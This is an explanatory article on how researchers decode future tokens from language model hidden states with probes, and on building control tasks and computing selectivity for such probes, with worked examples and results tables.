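# Control tasks and probe selectivity in decoding future tokens from language model activations

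## What does a future-token probe measure?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it does so. A future-token probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict a later token from the activations at an earlier point in the text. They use such probes to test whether a model has already determined part of what it will write. The results need careful interpretation because a correct prediction may reflect both information in the activations and what the probe learned during its own training.

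### Hidden states

Language models are usually autoregressive. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-J-6B, which assigns the highest probability to "New" after the prefix "Madison Square Garden is located in", then to "York" once "New" is added, then to "City". Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so one prefix can lead to different texts.

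Inside the model, each token position has a vector of numbers, which the layers update one after another. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. GPT-J-6B has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models probed in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. Information moves between positions only from earlier to later ones, so the hidden state for "in" can draw on "Madison", "Square" and "Garden" but on nothing after "in".

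The model converts its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) writes this step as rescaling the vector, multiplying it by an output matrix with one row for each vocabulary token, and applying the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The last-layer state for "in" therefore yields "New" almost directly. A future-token probe can test whether that state, or one from a lower layer, also yields "York".

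### Training a probe and scoring it

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. Researchers train a model on its original task and then freeze it. They then train a separate classifier to predict some property from the model's internal representations. The classifier's score depends on the model, but also on the classifier's form and training examples.

A future-token probe reads the hidden state at one position and predicts the token k places later. Researchers run the model over many texts, store the hidden state h at each position i for one layer, and pair it with the token at position i + k. They train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on held-out texts, usually with a separate probe for each layer and each k. In one experiment, Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 text sequences and tested on 200, which gave about 21,000 test predictions per probe.

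The simplest probe is linear:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here p is the list of probabilities the probe gives to the vocabulary, W is a matrix with one row per token, and b holds one number per token. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, plus its entry in b, which lets the probe favour a common token whatever the state contains. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct tokens more probable. A linear probe can still have many parameters. For Qwen3-32B, with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and states of 5,120 numbers, W has about 778 million entries.

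An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts a layer of its own in between:

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe compute new features from the state and then combine them, which a single weighted sum cannot do. Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared linear and MLP probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which introduced the random-label tests known as control tasks. The width of the middle layer is one of the main limits on how much an MLP probe can learn. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried widths from 1 to 1,024 when they probed for properties of a whole response, such as its length or the animal a story would feature.

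Another design reuses part of the model. Pal and colleagues trained a linear map from GPT-J's state at one position to its last-layer state at a later position, then used GPT-J's output step to convert the result into a token. This map has about 17 million weights, compared with about 206 million for a linear probe that scores the vocabulary directly.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the probe's highest-scoring token is the correct one, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which the correct token is among the probe's five highest-scoring tokens. Pal and colleagues instead use Precision@k, the share of cases in which the probe's highest-scoring token is among the *model's* k most probable tokens. (This k is unrelated to the offset.) Suppose the model ranks "York" first and "Jersey" second, and the probe's highest-scoring token is "Jersey". This is a success under Precision@5, but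 it is a success under top-5 accuracy only if "York" is also among the probe's top five. The two measures agree when k is 1, but for larger k, scores are not comparable across papers that use different definitions.

### Counting the offset

The number k is the offset. Counted from "in", "New" has offset 1, "York" offset 2 and "City" offset 3. Ma and Rui count this way, as do Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, who write the offset as τ. Pal and colleagues start from zero, so their N = 0 is the next token and their N = 1 is k = 2 here. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, also use k but place the target at i + k + 1, so their k = 1 is k = 2 here.

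An error of one in the offset matters because offset 1 is the next token, which the model was trained to predict. A probe's success there is not evidence that the model looks ahead, whereas success at offset 2 or beyond could be. Ma and Rui also found that accuracy falls steadily as the offset grows in general text, so two papers' results for "one token ahead" can differ greatly just because the papers count offsets differently. Some studies have no fixed offset. When the target is the rhyme word that ends the second line of a couplet, it lies about eight tokens past the line break on average, but the distance varies between couplets.

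### Three explanations of a correct guess

Suppose a probe reads the hidden state for "in" and correctly predicts "York" at offset 2. It could have reached that prediction in three different ways.

The model may already have computed "York", in which case the probe only has to read that prediction out of the state. To rate "New" as the most probable next token, the model probably has to have identified the place as New York, and its representation of the place can also be used to predict "York". The need to predict ahead is clearer with the English article, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Kim and Lee found that models forecast that word when choosing the article, and use its initial sound to choose.

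A probe can predict later tokens even if the model has not prepared for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model computes something useless for the next token because later positions will need it, from "breadcrumbs", in which features that help with the next token also happen to help later. Probe accuracy alone does not show which is occurring. In Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that features serving mainly later positions contributed less to look-ahead than features serving the next token, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

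The state may also hold only information from which the probe infers "York". The state for "in" encodes "New" as the expected next token, and a probe trained on many examples in which "York" follows "New" can learn to predict "York" from it. Or the state may contain the name "Madison Square Garden", copied from earlier positions, and the probe may have learned which city goes with it. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *ParaScopes* that a complex enough probe may use correlations to infer plans that the model does not have.

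These two explanations are not sharply distinct, because a hidden state is a function of the text so far and cannot contain anything about the future that the text does not already determine or suggest. Sion (2026) makes this point about models in general in *Before the Choice*, arguing that we need to explain how information already in the input comes to be represented, organised and perhaps used. The dispute over "York" is therefore about whether the model or the probe computed it. The model probably did most of the computation if one weighted sum is enough to get "York" out of the state, but the probe may have done it if that takes a wide MLP and a great deal of training data.

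Finally, the probe may succeed because of what it learns from its training labels. If "York" is a frequent label, the probe can get some predictions right by guessing it often, with little regard to the state. Given enough training passages about places in New York, it can also memorise which label goes with a recognisable pattern of activations. Hewitt and Liang observe that when a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Testing on unseen text only partly addresses this, since names and stock phrases recur across texts.

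Researchers use different checks for each possibility. To account for label frequencies, they compare the probe with a predictor that ignores the hidden state and uses only how common each token is. A control task, which keeps the inputs but assigns the labels at random, measures how much the probe can memorise. To test whether the probe is inferring the token from context, researchers use a context baseline, which predicts the same token from the text or from some simple part of it, such as the word "New" alone. Limiting the probe's capacity helps with both memorisation and context, because it makes the probe less able to memorise labels or infer the token itself. No score directly proves that the model had computed "York", but evidence against the other explanations supports this one. To test whether the model then *uses* what the probe found, researchers turn to interventions such as activation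 patching, in which they replace a hidden state and see whether the output changes.

Experimenters can occasionally design a task that the probe could not solve by itself. Wu and colleagues trained small models on sequences of random numbers in which later answers required the sine of ten times an earlier number. A linear probe could not have produced that sine from the raw input, because it has almost no linear relation to the number. So when the probe decoded the sine from the hidden states, the model must have computed it. With ordinary text, a probe may be able to infer the future token from the input, since almost anything in the sentence about Madison Square Garden is some evidence for "York".

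As Sion notes, a state may expose a future continuation through several mechanisms at once. If a probe is 40 per cent accurate over thousands of positions, its correct predictions probably include commas it guessed because commas are common, second halves of familiar names, and some tokens the model had already computed.

### Corpus tokens and generated tokens

"The correct token" can mean two things. A corpus target is the token k places further on in the original text. A generated target is the token the model produces k steps later when it continues from the same prefix. The two can easily differ. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", a writer might have put "midtown Manhattan" where the model produces "New York City". A probe that predicts "York" at offset 2 then matches the generated target but not the corpus target.

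Studies of planning usually use the model's generated token as the probe's target, because their aim is to find out what the model is going to write. With corpus tokens, a low score is hard to interpret, since the hidden state may have carried no prediction or may have clearly predicted something the text's author did not write. For this reason, Pochinkov and colleagues generated up to a million texts with the model under study. Dong and colleagues draw a similar distinction between probing a model's own output and using its hidden states as features for an outside task. Corpus tokens suit other questions, such as which features are useful for predicting later tokens. Rofin and colleagues studied that question and trained their look-ahead maps on tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection.

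A probe's accuracy also depends on how the model generates text. Under greedy decoding, the prefix determines the whole continuation, so a perfect predictor could in principle reach 100 per cent. Under sampling, the model draws each token at random from its predicted distribution, so even a probe that recovered the exact probabilities would often miss the token drawn.

The choice of examples can also narrow the gap between corpus and generated text. Pal and colleagues used GPT-J's own outputs as targets, but kept only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token in documents from the Pile, its training data. Decoding accuracy at these positions may not carry over to positions where GPT-J was wrong.

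Using the model's own generated tokens as targets ensures that the probe is predicting the right thing, but doesn't show how it does so. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a hypothetical model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict this model's tokens far in advance, even though counting in twos requires no plan.

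## What is a control task, and how is selectivity calculated?

A control task gives a probe's inputs random labels, drawn from the same set as the real ones, to measure how much the probe can learn by itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang introduced both ideas to check claims about grammar. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for labels such as "noun" and "verb", so their figures are not estimates of how probes behave on future tokens.

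### Why word identity matters

Hewitt and Liang's main task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence with its grammatical category. Their text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled English news sentences. The labels come from a set of 45 tags, including separate ones for singular and plural nouns. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reran the experiment and counted 950,028 words for training the probe, 40,117 for development and 56,684 for testing.

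The probe reads ELMo's vector for one word and predicts that word's tag. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built ELMo from two networks. One reads left to right and predicts the next word, while the other reads right to left and predicts the previous word. Each network has two layers, and joining their states gives every word a layer-1 vector and a layer-2 vector. Layer 0, below these, depends only on the word's spelling. Because layers 1 and 2 draw on the whole sentence, including later words, decoding a later word from them would not be evidence of prediction. It could be for GPT-J, whose hidden states draw only on earlier text.

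A word's identity strongly predicts its part-of-speech tag. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave each word in the test text its most frequent tag in the training text, and 89.9 per cent of these tags were correct. A probe that can identify a word from its vector can learn the same lookup, and can then score well even if the model does not represent parts of speech.

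Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates the problem with an invented language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model represents the words with only two symbols, which do not distinguish R from S. If the model's vectors also identify each word, a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. Its high accuracy would then suggest that the model distinguishes R from S, when only the probe has learned to do so.

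### Structure and randomness

A control task isolates this kind of memorisation. Its construction depends on the difference between a word type, meaning an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token, meaning one occurrence of that entry in a text. "Fans park near the park" has five word tokens but four word types, because "park" occurs twice. Hewitt and Liang set two requirements:

- **Structure:** the label of a word token is a fixed function of its word type.
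- **Randomness:** the label of each word type is an independent random draw.

For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of the 45 tags for each word type v in the vocabulary. If C(v) is the tag drawn for v, the control labels for a sentence of T words are:

f_control(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T))

One possible draw would label the example sentence like this:

| | Fans | park | near | the | park |
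|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | plural noun | verb | preposition | determiner | singular noun |
| Control label | past-tense verb | preposition | singular noun | adjective | preposition |

The real tag of "park" depends on its role in the sentence, but its control label is the same in every sentence. Context therefore doesn't help with the control task. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the label it learned for that word.

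Hewitt and Liang assigned each word type one of the 45 tags at random, with probabilities matching the tags' frequencies in the real data. A tag that covers 10 per cent of real word tokens therefore has a 10 per cent chance of going to any given word type. This keeps label frequencies similar in the two tasks, so a probe that always guessed the most common label would get roughly the same score on both, and its selectivity would be close to zero.

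Because the control labels are random, the language model cannot have learned them during its own training. If the labels followed a real property of words, such as length, the model might have encoded that property, and a high control score would no longer show what the probe had learned by itself.

Structure allows a probe to do well on text it has not seen. In an earlier experiment, described in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) removed structure by giving each training image a random label. They then trained standard image classifiers on these labels. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a network called Inception fitted the random training labels with 100 per cent accuracy. It scored 9.78 per cent on test images, about the same as guessing, because nothing it had memorised applied to new images.

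Such labels can show that a network is able to store many arbitrary facts, but they can't serve as a baseline for a probe's test accuracy because every probe would score at chance on held-out text. When each word type has a fixed random label, a probe that learns the label for "park" in training can use it whenever "park" appears in the test text. Researchers need to measure this kind of memorisation because it could also raise the probe's score on the real task.

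### The ceiling on control accuracy

No probe can reach perfect accuracy on the control task, because some words in the test text never occur in the training text and their labels are assigned at random. Hewitt and Liang therefore calculate the maximum accuracy as the share of test tokens whose word types occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, describe a procedure that reaches this ceiling without any training of weights. It looks up the label of every word that occurred in training and guesses the commonest label for every other word. If u is the share of test tokens with unseen types, and m is the share of those for which the commonest label is correct, its accuracy is:

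ceiling = 1 − u(1 − m)

Brants's paper on the part-of-speech tagger *TnT* reports that 2.9 per cent of test words in the Penn Treebank were unknown. Suppose that guessing the most common label is right for 15 per cent of these. The ceiling on control-task accuracy would then be 1 − 0.029 × 0.85, or about 97.5 per cent. Good probes score about the same on the real tags, so a probe that memorised the label of every word type would have a selectivity near zero.

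### Calculating selectivity

Selectivity compares two probes of the same design, trained separately on the same vectors:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on ELMo's layer 1. The linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real tags and 71.2 per cent accurate on the control labels:

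97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

The MLP probe was 97.3 per cent accurate on the real tags and 92.8 per cent accurate on the control labels:

97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the MLP probe memorises far more on the control task, where it comes within about five points of the estimated ceiling. This is partly because it is larger. With ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors, it has about 1.07 million weights, while the linear probe has about 46,000. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task might come from its greater capacity, and they showed that much narrower MLP probes are more selective. Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels, so making a probe linear does not by itself prevent memorisation.

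A linear probe scores 71.2 per cent on the control task, where it can only memorise. A probe trained on the real tags may learn an easier pattern and memorise very little, so subtracting the control score from the real score does not show how much of the real score comes from memorisation. Low selectivity therefore means that the real score could reflect either memorisation or information about the tags in the activations. High selectivity makes memorisation of word types a less plausible explanation.

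Hewitt and Liang described selectivity as a way to put a probe's accuracy in the context of its capacity to memorise. Some later descriptions are more confident, such as the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, which takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang's description fits the calculation better, because a control task built on word types tests for only one way a probe could succeed by itself.

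In Belinkov's formal definition, selectivity depends on the probe, the model, the model's training data and both sets of probing labels. The same type of probe, such as a linear one, can have quite different selectivity on two layers of the same model.

### A control for sentence structure

Hewitt and Liang's other task was dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, each word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. In "Fans park near the park", the head of "Fans" is the verb "park". The probe has to predict the position of each word's head.

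Here, Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one of three rules with equal probability. A word of that type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. If "the" is assigned the last-word rule, every "the" attaches to the final word of its sentence. A random tag would not work as a control because the possible answers are positions, whose number varies with sentence length. With these rules, the label is still a fixed function of the word type once the sentence is given, and the choice of rule is still random.

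The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It scores word j as the head of word i by computing h_jᵀAh_i + b from their vectors, where A is a matrix of learned weights, and then applies a softmax across all positions. The MLP probes also score one pair at a time, but pass the two vectors through hidden layers.

Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on ELMo's layer 1 with their default settings, which place no special limits on the probes:

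| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

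(The selectivity of 4.2 differs from the subtraction by 0.1, presumably because of rounding.)

The bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.6 at the default settings. The text of their paper gives 16.7, but their results table lists that figure for a bilinear probe trained with dropout, which sets a random share of the inputs to zero during training.

The MLP probe with one hidden layer has negative selectivity, so it learned the random rules better than the real dependency edges. This can happen because the two tasks differ in difficulty. To find a word's head, a probe needs information about how the sentence fits together. For the control task, it only needs to identify the word, apply one of three rules, and tell which positions are first and last. A selectivity of 6.6 on dependency edges is therefore not directly comparable with 26.0 on part-of-speech tags.

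The MLP probes were also 3.3 to 4.9 points more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real edges. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntactic trees, in which case a researcher could reasonably choose an MLP despite its lower selectivity.

### Comparing layers with an untrained network

Researchers often use probes to find out which layer of a model best represents a property. Several studies found that part-of-speech probes did better on ELMo's layer 1 than on its layer 2. Peters and colleagues, for example, reported 97.3 per cent accuracy on layer 1 and 96.8 per cent on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the difference might reflect how easily a probe can recognise words at each layer.

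They also probed an untrained network with the same general design as ELMo's upper layers. It received ELMo's layer-0 word vectors, but its own weights were random, so it mixed information from across the sentence without having learned anything about language. Its score on the real labels shows how much a probe can achieve without the training of the layers under study. The control task complements this baseline by keeping the model's vectors and changing the labels.

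For part-of-speech tagging, the results were as follows, with control accuracies for the untrained network and layer 2 calculated by subtracting selectivity from real accuracy:

| Vectors | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
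| Untrained network | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 1 beats layer 2 by 0.6 points in accuracy but trails it by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word from its vector and use that to predict the tag. If so, layer 1's small lead in accuracy would not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

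Voita and Titov's rerun supports the part of this explanation about word identity. They used an MLP probe with two hidden layers and scored it on the test set, whereas Hewitt and Liang had used the development set. Control accuracy fell from 96.3 per cent at layer 0 to 91.9 at layer 1 and 89.4 at layer 2, so words do become harder to recognise in higher layers. Accuracy on the real tags was 93.7, 97.5 and 97.3 per cent at the same layers, which means tagging was least accurate at layer 0, where word identity was easiest to recover.

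These results do not show that the probes on layer 1 relied on word identity when predicting real tags. Hewitt writes in his blog post that the result is consistent with this explanation but "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but their selectivity figures for the bilinear probe on dependency edges are 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2.

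The results from the untrained network are a stronger reason to look beyond accuracy. An MLP probe scored 97.1 per cent on the real tags with the untrained network and 97.0 per cent with ELMo's layer 2, so accuracy alone gives no sign that training taught layer 2 anything about parts of speech. The difference appears on the random labels, where the probe scored 95.5 per cent with the untrained network and only 88.2 per cent with layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on layer 2 has less access to word identity, and so must get its accuracy from something that the model learned.

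Zhang and Bowman had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They compared trained networks with one whose weights, including its word vectors, were random. With the full set of labelled sentences, a probe on the random network reached about 94 per cent on part-of-speech tags, only three points behind the best trained model. With 1 per cent of the sentences, its accuracy fell to about 75 per cent, below the word lookup's 81.8 per cent on the same data, while a probe on the best trained model still reached about 95 per cent. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe was memorising which tags went with which combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to name the words near a given position, and found that the probes did so better on untrained networks than on any trained one.

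### Other models and other cues

Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than MLP probes, and Li and Subramani (2025) found the same in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which applied the same kind of control to 25 newer models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. They probed for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for its lexeme, the base word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). Selectivity was about 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. For lexemes it was close to zero, even though accuracy in the early layers was between 0.8 and 1.0.

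Li and Subramani take the lexeme result to mean that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real labels have almost the same structure as the control labels, and any probe that can recognise "walked" can learn either label for it. Selectivity is therefore likely to be near zero even if the model represents lexemes clearly. Inflection is different because thousands of words share a few categories, so a probe that has learned what past-tense verbs have in common can classify one that wasn't in its training data.

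Researchers can also assign a control task's random labels by cues other than word type that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for all words of the same type.

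Another control shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. This preserved each position's success rate but removed any connection between a label and its state. The study measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and it was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers. The probes were therefore detecting some difference between successful and unsuccessful states at the same position.

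## How can a control task be built when the label is a future token?

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, every occurrence of a word gets the same random tag. A future-token probe reads the activation at one token and predicts a later token, so researchers have to decide what the random label should depend on. The same probe result can give a selectivity of 25 points with one control and −15 with another.

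### Why the original recipe does not carry over

Suppose a future-token probe reads the state for "in", and the correct answer at offset 2 is "York". If the random label depends on "in", the control tests whether the probe can identify the current token and memorise an arbitrary label for it. If the label depends on "York", the control only renames the correct answer. A researcher could also draw a new random label for each example, regardless of either token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but doesn't specify which of these methods to use.

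The label set is also much larger, because it is the whole vocabulary instead of 45 tags. Labels drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would mostly be rare tokens, whereas real targets are often commas or "the". Drawing each label in proportion to how often it occurs as a real target, as Hewitt and Liang did with tags, avoids this mismatch. The larger label set also gives a linear probe more room to memorise, because the probe has a separate row of weights for every label.

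### A random target for each current token

The closest equivalent of the original control assigns each token in the vocabulary one random target, which is the label wherever that token is the current one. If it assigns "seven" to "in", the probe has to predict "seven" from every state for "in".

This control keeps the hidden states and leaves the current token useful as a cue, but it removes any connection between the target and either the earlier context or the real continuation. It also gives each token a single target, whereas in real text many different tokens can come two places after "in". Pimentel and colleagues objected to the same feature of the original control, in which "love" is always a noun or always a verb. Their objection is stronger for future tokens, because a token's identity usually reveals much less about a later token than about its own part of speech.

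Label frequencies in the control task match those of the real task only on average. A very common token may account for several per cent of all positions, and all of those positions get the same randomly drawn target.

Researchers can also make the label depend on more than one token. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied when 12 properties become readable from the hidden states of two Pythia language models during training. Some were statistics of short token sequences, such as a token's probability given the one or two tokens before it. As a control for these, they drew one random value for each pair or triple of tokens. A future-token control built this way would test whether the probe can memorise targets for short phrases.

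### Shuffling all the targets

A simpler method is to pool the targets and reassign them at random among the hidden states. This full shuffle keeps the states and the number of times each target occurs, but it destroys every connection between a state and its target, including any that comes from the current token. On new text, a probe can do no better than guess the most common target every time.

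A full shuffle therefore measures much the same thing as a predictor that ignores the hidden state. Ma and Rui used such a predictor in their future-token study, a unigram model based only on how often each token occurred in the text their language models had generated.

Shuffling all the labels would bring any probe down to chance on new examples, however much it could memorise. Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from this control than it supports. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes to sort hidden states into three classes, according to the state of the evidence available to a model that answers from retrieved documents. Accuracy on the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models, while accuracy on shuffled labels averaged 0.332, about what guessing would give. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate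 arbitrary classes. The shuffled result does not establish this, but it does make it unlikely that label frequencies or a fault in the scoring explain the real accuracy.

### Shuffling among examples with the same current token

A narrower shuffle exchanges targets only between examples that share a current token. For example, a target that followed "in" goes to another state for "in". This within-token shuffle preserves how often each target follows each current token, and therefore the overall label frequencies. It breaks the link between the target and everything else in the state, such as the name "Madison Square Garden" or a prediction the model has already made.

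A probe trained on these targets can learn which target most often follows each token, but nothing else that helps on new text. If the real probe does better, it must be using other information in the state. That information could still be earlier words from which the probe infers the answer, so researchers also need predictors given only the text.

Rare tokens weaken this control. If a current token occurs only once, its example has no other to swap with and keeps its real target. When n examples share a current token, each has a 1/n chance of keeping its own target in a random shuffle, so on average one example per group does, whatever the group's size. In a dataset of 20,000 examples with 5,000 different current tokens, about 5,000 examples, a quarter of the data, would keep their own targets. The control probe could then learn from those examples how activations really relate to future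 tokens.

For offset 2, a researcher might exchange targets only between examples with the same *next* token, to test whether the state helps to predict "York" beyond what "New" already implies. But holding more of the context fixed makes the groups of matching examples smaller, so more examples keep their real targets.

### Relabelling the vocabulary

The random label can instead depend on the future token. A researcher chooses a random one-to-one mapping π from the vocabulary to itself and replaces each target y with π(y). If π("York") is "seven", the probe must predict "seven" wherever "York" was the right answer. This resembles Hewitt and Liang's method, since the label is a fixed, random function of a token type. However, it only renames the targets, so whatever made them predictable is still there.

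A probe with a freely trained output layer can undo the change exactly. Take a linear probe trained on the real targets, with weights W and biases b. Its score for token v is

s_v = w_v · h + b_v

where w_v is row v of W. Now build a second probe by moving each row, and its bias, to the place of the new label:

w′_π(v) = w_v  and  b′_π(v) = b_v

For every hidden state h, the second probe's score for π(v) is

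s′_π(v) = w′_π(v) · h + b′_π(v) = w_v · h + b_v = s_v

The second probe therefore ranks π(v) exactly where the first ranked v, so the renamed target always gets the same rank as the real target. The two probes have identical top-1 accuracy, top-5 accuracy and training loss.

Every probe for the real task has exactly one counterpart for the renamed task, with the same loss and weights of the same size, and training is equally likely to find either one. Selectivity is therefore zero, apart from random variation between training runs, whatever the hidden states contain and however much the probe can memorise. The same proof applies to an MLP probe, because the rows of its last layer can be reordered in the same way.

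The proof does not cover a probe that uses the model's own output matrix, as in the design by Pal and colleagues. Leaving out the rescaling step, such a probe computes softmax(U(Mh + c)), where U is the output matrix. Training adjusts M and c but keeps U fixed, so the probe cannot rearrange U's rows to match the renamed targets. Adjusting M and c usually cannot fully compensate, so accuracy falls on the renamed targets and selectivity is positive.

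This positive selectivity comes from the mismatch between the new names and the model's output matrix U, which lowers accuracy on the control task. If the researcher rearranged the rows of U to match the new names, the original M and c would give the original accuracy again. The hidden states are the same in both tasks, so the selectivity is not evidence about them.

The choice of output matrix can greatly change what a hidden state appears to contain. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a hidden state from an early training stage of Pythia-1B, at the end of the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The state favoured "is" over "are" with the output matrix from that stage, but "are" over "is" with the matrix from the end of training. In a smaller Pythia model, they found that the rows of the output matrix become organised by meaning, so a linear classifier can pick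 out categories such as nouns for animals. Random renaming breaks up this organisation. A probe with a fixed output matrix can therefore benefit from this organisation on the real task but not on the control, so its selectivity partly reflects the matrix.

### A worked example

Invented data with two current tokens, A and B, and two possible targets, x and y, show how far the controls can differ:

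| Current token | Target x | Target y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| B | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Always guessing y is right 600 times, or 60 per cent of the time. Guessing x when the current token is A and y when it is B is right 280 + 480 = 760 times, or 76 per cent.

Now suppose a probe that reads the hidden states reaches 85 per cent on the real targets. If every control probe does as well as its task allows, and the test data have the same proportions as the training data, the results are:

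| Control | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all targets | 60 | 25 |
| Shuffle among examples with the same current token | 76 | 9 |
| Random target for each current token | 100 | −15 |
| One-to-one relabelling | 85 | 0 |

With the full shuffle, selectivity is 25 points, which is the probe's entire gain over label frequencies. The current token alone could account for 16 of those points. With the within-token shuffle, selectivity is the remaining 9 points, which must come from other information in the state.

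The selectivity of −15 is negative because the current token, A or B, fully determines the control target but not the real one. It does not mean that the states lack information about the real target. Even a perfect lookup of the current token would score 76 per cent on the real task and 100 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of −24. The control accuracy of 100 per cent shows that the probe can identify the current token and memorise a target for it, but subtracting it from the real score does not measure the amount of information about the future.

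Control probes may not do as well as their tasks allow. Suppose a probe has enough capacity to memorise its shuffled training targets. On new text, it may then guess x about 40 per cent of the time and y about 60 per cent, with no relation to the correct answers, instead of always guessing y. Its accuracy would be

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52

Selectivity against this control is 33 instead of 25, although the real probe is no better. The same memorisation would reduce accuracy on the within-token shuffle from 76 to 64 per cent, raising selectivity from 9 to 21. Memorisation lowers selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's design, but it can raise selectivity when the targets are shuffled and the test text is new. Researchers can check for this by comparing the control probe's accuracy with the 60 and 76 per cent calculated directly from the counts.

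### How the train–test split changes the control

A control that assigns one random target to each current token can detect memorisation only if the same tokens occur in the training and test texts. If a researcher put every example of the token "in" into the test set, the probe could not learn that token's random target during training, and the control would show only the effect of label frequencies.

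This problem is more likely when labels depend on longer sequences, because more of the test sequences will be new. The problem can also make selectivity larger than the score on the real task. Wang and colleagues measured their numerical predictions with R², which is zero for always predicting the average value and negative for anything worse. If a control probe does worse than that on sequences it has never seen, subtracting its negative R² raises selectivity above the real R².

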